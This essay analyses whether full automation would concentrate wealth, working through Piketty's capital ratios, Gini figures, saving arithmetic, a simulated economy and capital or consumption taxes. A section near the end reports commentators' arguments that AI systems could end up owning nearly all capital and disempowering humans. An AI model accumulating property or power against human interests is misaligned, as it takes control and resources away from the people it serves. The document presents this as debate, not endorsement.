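In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi quotes Patel's shorter answer to the argument about human services. Patel doesn't see why sports and restaurants would hold up the building of a Dyson sphere, a hypothetical structure that would collect a star's energy. This works as an argument about the quantity of capital, but capital's share of income also depends on what the capital is worth.

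This difference doesn't appear in the AK model, which has only one good that people can either consume or turn into capital, so a unit of capital is always worth one unit of consumption. Trammell thinks this assumption will fail, because machines can build other machines without human help while some consumption still requires a person. Suppose a robot can turn itself into 100 robots in a year, but the price of a robot falls by 99% relative to a concert ticket. The owner then has 100 times as many robots but can buy only as many tickets as before.

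A fall in the price of capital also changes the law, whose derivation assumed that asset prices don't diverge permanently from other prices. If existing capital loses a fraction q of its value each year relative to consumption, and s doesn't count this loss, the long-run ratio becomes

β = s/(g + q)

If s is 20% and g is 5%, β is 4 when capital prices hold steady and 1 when they fall 15% a year. So a country could be adding many robots while its measured β fell. If statisticians treated the price fall as depreciation, they would record lower saving and income, and the original formula would fit again.

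Even as capital gets cheaper, its share of income depends on what wealthy people want to buy. If they want ever more robots, or new products that only robots can make, capital's share can still approach 100%. If they mostly want human services, the share can fall even while the number of robots grows rapidly. Full automation makes a capital share near 100% possible, and Trammell's argument about new goods makes it plausible, but neither the law nor the AK model implies that it will happen.

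### Labour's share today

Trammell and Patel say capital's share of income in developed countries has historically been between 20% and 40%. They put its recent peak in the American nonfarm business sector at 44%, which leaves 56% for labour. Imas cites research finding that the apparent fall in labour's share disappears if the accounting rules are kept constant.

The 44% includes money that replaces worn-out capital, so it isn't α as Piketty defines it. For the same reason, owners wouldn't net half of all income if employee pay fell below half of gross domestic income (the total income from production before depreciation). If employees receive $49 of every $100, around $15 of the rest covers depreciation. The remaining $36 includes sales and property taxes and the earnings of self-employed people, which are partly pay for their own work. The rest of the $36 is profit, interest and rent.

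A low labour share in one industry can also be misleading, because people may have done much of the work further up the supply chain. Trammell says that across the whole chain, capital's share of the value of American computers and electronics has been stable at around 50%. Full automation would bring capital's share close to 100% for at least some goods.

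## From capital income to concentrated wealth: Trammell and Patel's argument and its critics

If nearly all income goes to capital, income inequality depends on who owns the capital, which neither β nor α measures. If everyone owned the same amount, a capital share of 100% would make incomes equal. Trammell and Patel argue that ownership is already very unequal, and that full automation would remove the forces that keep it from becoming more unequal.

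### Who owns what at the start

Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. About a quarter of Americans own nothing or owe more than they own. If all income came from capital and all capital earned the same return, the income Gini would rise to about 0.75. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

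Trammell and Patel expect an even higher figure, because some kinds of capital would gain much more than others. About half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is real estate, mostly their own homes. A cheap house doesn't help anyone make chips, robots or energy, and the very rich won't bid for it. Land might become valuable as solar panels and robot factories spread, but it is a small part of what most homeowners have paid for. The median American house costs $411,000, which would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana. The rest of a home's value comes from the building and being near other people, and Trammell and Patel expect both to matter less.

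Company shares are more likely to gain, and far fewer people own them. Among American households, the wealthiest 1% hold 54% of publicly traded shares, the next 9% hold 39%, and the poorer half hold 1%. Those figures give a Gini of 0.90 even if ownership is equal within each group. Trammell and Patel say the true figure is probably higher, and it has to be, because averaging within groups can only lower a Gini. Rognlie found that the long-run rise in capital's share came from housing, so the gains from shares would go to a narrower group than past gains did.

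### How fortunes grow apart

In an economy where all income comes from capital, a fortune's annual growth rate is its owner's saving rate times its return. Suppose two groups start with equal wealth and both earn a 25% return. If the first saves 60% of its income and the second saves 20%, the first group's wealth grows by 15% a year and the second's by 5%.

| Year | First group's share of capital | National saving rate | Growth rate | β |
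|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% | 10% | 4 |
| 10 | 71% | 49% | 12% | 4 |
| 25 | 91% | 56% | 14% | 4 |
| 50 | 99% | 60% | 15% | 4 |

β equals s/g in every row and never changes, although one group ends up with almost everything. The second group isn't getting poorer in absolute terms. Its wealth more than triples in 25 years, and for the first seven years it consumes more than the first group does.

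Unequal returns concentrate wealth faster. Piketty found that the largest American university endowments earned the highest returns between 1980 and 2010, which he attributed to better managers and a wider choice of investments. If the first group earned 30% and the second 20%, the first would own 96% of the wealth after 25 years. β would fall from 4 to about 3.4 because capital would earn more on average. Wealth can therefore become more concentrated while β declines.

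Attitudes to risk also affect how concentrated wealth becomes. Suppose an investment is equally likely each year to double or to lose 60%. It gains 20% on average, but someone who puts everything into it loses about 11% in a typical year. Someone who puts in a third of their wealth each year, and keeps the rest in cash, typically gains about 3%. A third is the share given by the Kelly rule, which maximises the long-run growth rate of a fortune. Trammell and Patel point out that if everyone saves at the same rate and has the same opportunities, the people who roughly follow this rule will almost certainly end up with nearly everything.

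Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* attributes an earlier version of the argument, with a milder outcome, to the blogger No Set Gauge. In that version, everyone gets equally good investment advice from AI and earns the same return, so inequality stays at its current level. This follows only if people also save at the same rate.

### What would no longer reset the distribution

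Wages are a large part of why this hasn't happened already. Capital accumulation has tended to raise wages, and young people can save from them, so each generation builds some wealth of its own. Without wages, children would have only what their parents gave them. Since parents usually keep most of their wealth until they die, Trammell and Patel expect a growing wealth gap between old and young, especially if people live much longer.

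Today, new companies also change who holds the most wealth. Founders and early employees keep a large part of what a successful start-up earns, so the biggest new fortunes don't all go to people who were already the richest. If AI systems start and run the companies, the owners of those systems also get the founders' share.

Some heirs would still squander their fortunes, but they could never earn the money back, and the capital would pass to people who save more. Trammell and Patel expect the rich to try to prevent this with trusts that limit what their descendants can spend. Foundations could grow very fast. American law generally requires them to spend at least 5% of their assets each year, but at a return of 25%, a foundation that spent only the minimum would save 80% of its income.

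If production no longer needed workers, poor countries would lose their main way of catching up with rich ones. For about 75 years they have on average grown faster than rich countries, because imported equipment and methods made their underused workers more productive. Without the need for workers, a country's income per person would stay roughly proportional to the capital it started with. Natural resources wouldn't help much, since they earn only about 5% of world income and foreigners own many of the resources in poor countries.

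In Patel's June 2026 discussion, Trammell suggested that poor countries start investing in the AI supply chain now, because even small savings would grow quickly at high returns. Imas thought these countries might also benefit if AI turns out like electricity, which enriched its users more than the power companies. Imas said this depends partly on whether openly available models stay close behind the best ones.

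### Can ordinary savers buy in?

Trammell and Patel's case for unequal returns relies partly on companies that ordinary people can't invest in. Private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. The usual explanation is that more of a company's value now lies in technology that outsiders can't easily assess and the company doesn't want to reveal. Young firms often grow fastest while they are still private, so the public misses out on that growth.

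By June, Trammell was more optimistic. He guessed that buying a broad index of companies would get easier, partly because AI could do much of the disclosure work that discourages firms from going public. He also expected OpenAI and Anthropic to list their shares soon.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went public in November 2026. Randall (2026), in *Anthropic IPO opens retail access to AI at scale*, described the offering as bringing the most advanced AI to individual investors for the first time. The day before trading was due to begin, Parry reported in *Anthropic IPO* (2026) that the company expected to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, valuing it at $1.26 trillion to $1.41 trillion. The Chinese business outlet Yicai reported in *Anthropic IPO中约15%股份售予散户投资者* (2026) that about 15% of the shares sold went to individual investors. The planned offering covered only about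 5% of the company, so by that figure individual investors bought less than 1% of Anthropic.

Anyone with a brokerage account can now buy more, so the listing is evidence for Trammell's guess. But founders, staff and private investors had already received the gains from the growth that made the company worth more than a trillion dollars. Easier access also only makes returns more equal, and the two groups in the table end up with very different wealth even though they earn identical returns. In 2022, 42% of Americans owned no shares.

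### Would anyone keep saving that much?

Imas doubts that rich people would keep accumulating wealth. He argued in the discussion that people usually want it for comfort and admiration, and that past tycoons ended up building libraries. Once the rich have all the machine-made goods they want, the return on capital should fall and they should spend more. Imas said he had no answer to Trammell and Patel's reply that a few exceptions are enough, because people who never tire of capital save more and eventually own most of it.

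If the group that saves 60% starts with 1% of the capital instead of half, though, it needs about 50 years to own half and 76 years to own 91%. Trammell points out that people with unlimited ambitions have always existed, but they didn't take over the economy because they died and their heirs or foundations spent the money. So the reply works only if some people live much longer or their trusts hold for generations. Returns must also stay high while everyone else loses interest in having more capital.

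### Would people own the capital at all?

In a comment on Trammell and Patel's essay, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit objected that AIs would probably end up owning the capital, rather than the heirs of today's rich. He cited *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, which rejects the idea that people would by default live comfortably off an economy run by AI. In Kulveit's summary, rapid technological change keeps creating new kinds of capital, and AIs would know better than people which to buy.

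Zvi makes a similar argument and thinks the distribution of wealth among humans is the wrong thing to worry about. He argues that if the law lets AIs own property, they will end up with all of it, and if it doesn't, they will find it hard to do business. The saving arithmetic supports the first claim, since an AI that owned capital and consumed nothing would grow its wealth at the full 25% a year, faster than either group in the table.

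Guive Assadi argues in an interview with Daniel Filan, *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (Filan 2026), that giving AIs property rights would protect human owners. AIs that owned property would avoid seizing anyone else's, because doing so could disrupt the capital markets they depend on. People could then live entirely off their investments. This addresses the fear of theft, but even if people kept everything they own, their share of total wealth could still shrink towards zero.

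The technology analyst Ben Thompson finds the scenario implausible. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* (January 2026), he calls it odd that such capable AI would still obey humans and the property laws of 2025. He also asks why owning robots would matter if everyone's material needs were met.

Trammell and Patel present a conditional argument about what follows if Piketty's model of inequality applies to an economy whose growth comes from capital. Zvi grants that the conclusion follows if people keep most of the capital and governments respect property claims of any size, but he doesn't expect either to happen. So Thompson's doubt is a reason to think the scenario unlikely, not evidence of a flaw in the reasoning. His point about abundance is separate. Zvi would happily live in a world where he had a thousand times his present wealth and other people owned galaxies, but he worries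 that those owners would use their wealth to gain political power.

### A simulated economy

In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, Wossnig (2026) modelled how ownership might change among 2,000 households over 600 periods, as machines go from doing half of all tasks to about 95%. Some households persistently earn higher returns than others. Households spend 85% of wages but only 35% of capital income, and in each period newcomers with little wealth replace about 2% of households.

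Without taxes, the wealth Gini settles at about 0.63, barely above its starting value of roughly 0.6, even though the ratio of capital to output roughly triples. Differences in returns have a much bigger effect. The Gini ends at 0.44 if the standard deviation of returns is 3 percentage points and at 0.75 if it is 7 points.

The model does not produce runaway inequality, but it leaves out the conditions that Trammell and Patel think would cause it. Capital and labour are still complements (σ = 0.6), so people earn wages and buy shares with them. Poor households also steadily replace rich ones, which is the kind of reset that full automation might end.

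The model is more informative about taxes. A yearly wealth tax of 2% lowers the Gini to about 0.15, and a 1% tax lowers it to 0.19. A 30% income tax that funds a universal basic income leaves it at 0.58. Wossnig warns that the effect of the wealth tax is an upper bound, because in the model the state takes over shares without affecting their prices. The state also ends up owning most of the capital, so the low Gini measures inequality only in the wealth that households still hold.

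In another version, a foreign company owns the AI and charges a licence fee worth about 13% of the country's output. It spends the proceeds on local shares and eventually owns about 70% of the country's capital. Taxing the fee at 30% and paying the revenue to residents lowers that share to 40%. The 70% is an extreme case, because the owner can spend its income only on local assets, but it shows how a country could lose its capital without anyone seizing it.

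### Taxing capital or consumption

Trammell and Patel favour Piketty's remedy, a progressive global tax on capital. Full automation would remove one common objection to it, since nobody would need an incentive to work hard. But the tax would reduce growth more than it would today, because growth would depend on saving.

In the two-group example, an annual tax of 10% on the first group's wealth would slow its growth to the second group's 5%, if the group paid the tax out of savings. The groups would stay equal, but the economy would grow at 5% a year instead of approaching 15%, unless the people who received the money invested it.

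The tax would have to be worldwide because investors could build their next factories elsewhere. Suppose they have equal capital in two countries and start reinvesting all their income in the one with lower taxes. Ignoring depreciation, that country would have twice as much capital as the other after about eight years if the return is 5%, but in under two years if it is 25%, so a successful tax haven might soon outgrow the countries that wanted to punish it.

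Albrecht argues that even a worldwide tax on capital income would fall on workers as long as labour still matters, because savers can avoid it by saving less. If savers require a 4% return after tax, a 20% tax means capital must earn 5% before tax. Investment falls until capital is scarce enough to earn that much, and workers with less equipment earn lower wages.

β falls further when capital substitutes easily for labor. With the constant-σ formula for the return, it drops by 11% if σ is 0.5 and by 28% if σ is 1.5. Giving workers the revenue wouldn't fully compensate them in the long run, because the missing capital would have earned more than the 4% its owners required, and the difference would have gone to wages. This is a good argument against a heavy capital tax during the transition, but it loses its force under full automation, when hardly any wages are left to reduce.

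In a note they added in January 2026, Trammell and Patel acknowledge an alternative, a flat consumption tax whose revenue the government divides equally among everyone. In an AK economy, this tax causes no loss of efficiency. It doesn't discourage saving because people pay the same rate whenever they spend.

Suppose that in year 25 of the example, the government takes half of what each group spends and divides the money equally between them. If they spend what they receive, the first group consumes twice as much as the second instead of nearly five times as much. But the first group still owns 91% of the capital. Trammell and Patel therefore think a flat consumption tax is not enough for anyone who worries about the power that comes with ownership. Zvi adds that AIs don't consume in the ordinary sense, so the tax would miss them.

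In June, Trammell suggested taxing consumption, or something else with a broad base, and using the revenue to buy shares for everyone. Imas sees an advantage in this over a basic income, because a basic income would leave people dependent on whoever holds office. He said the difficulty is knowing which shares to buy.
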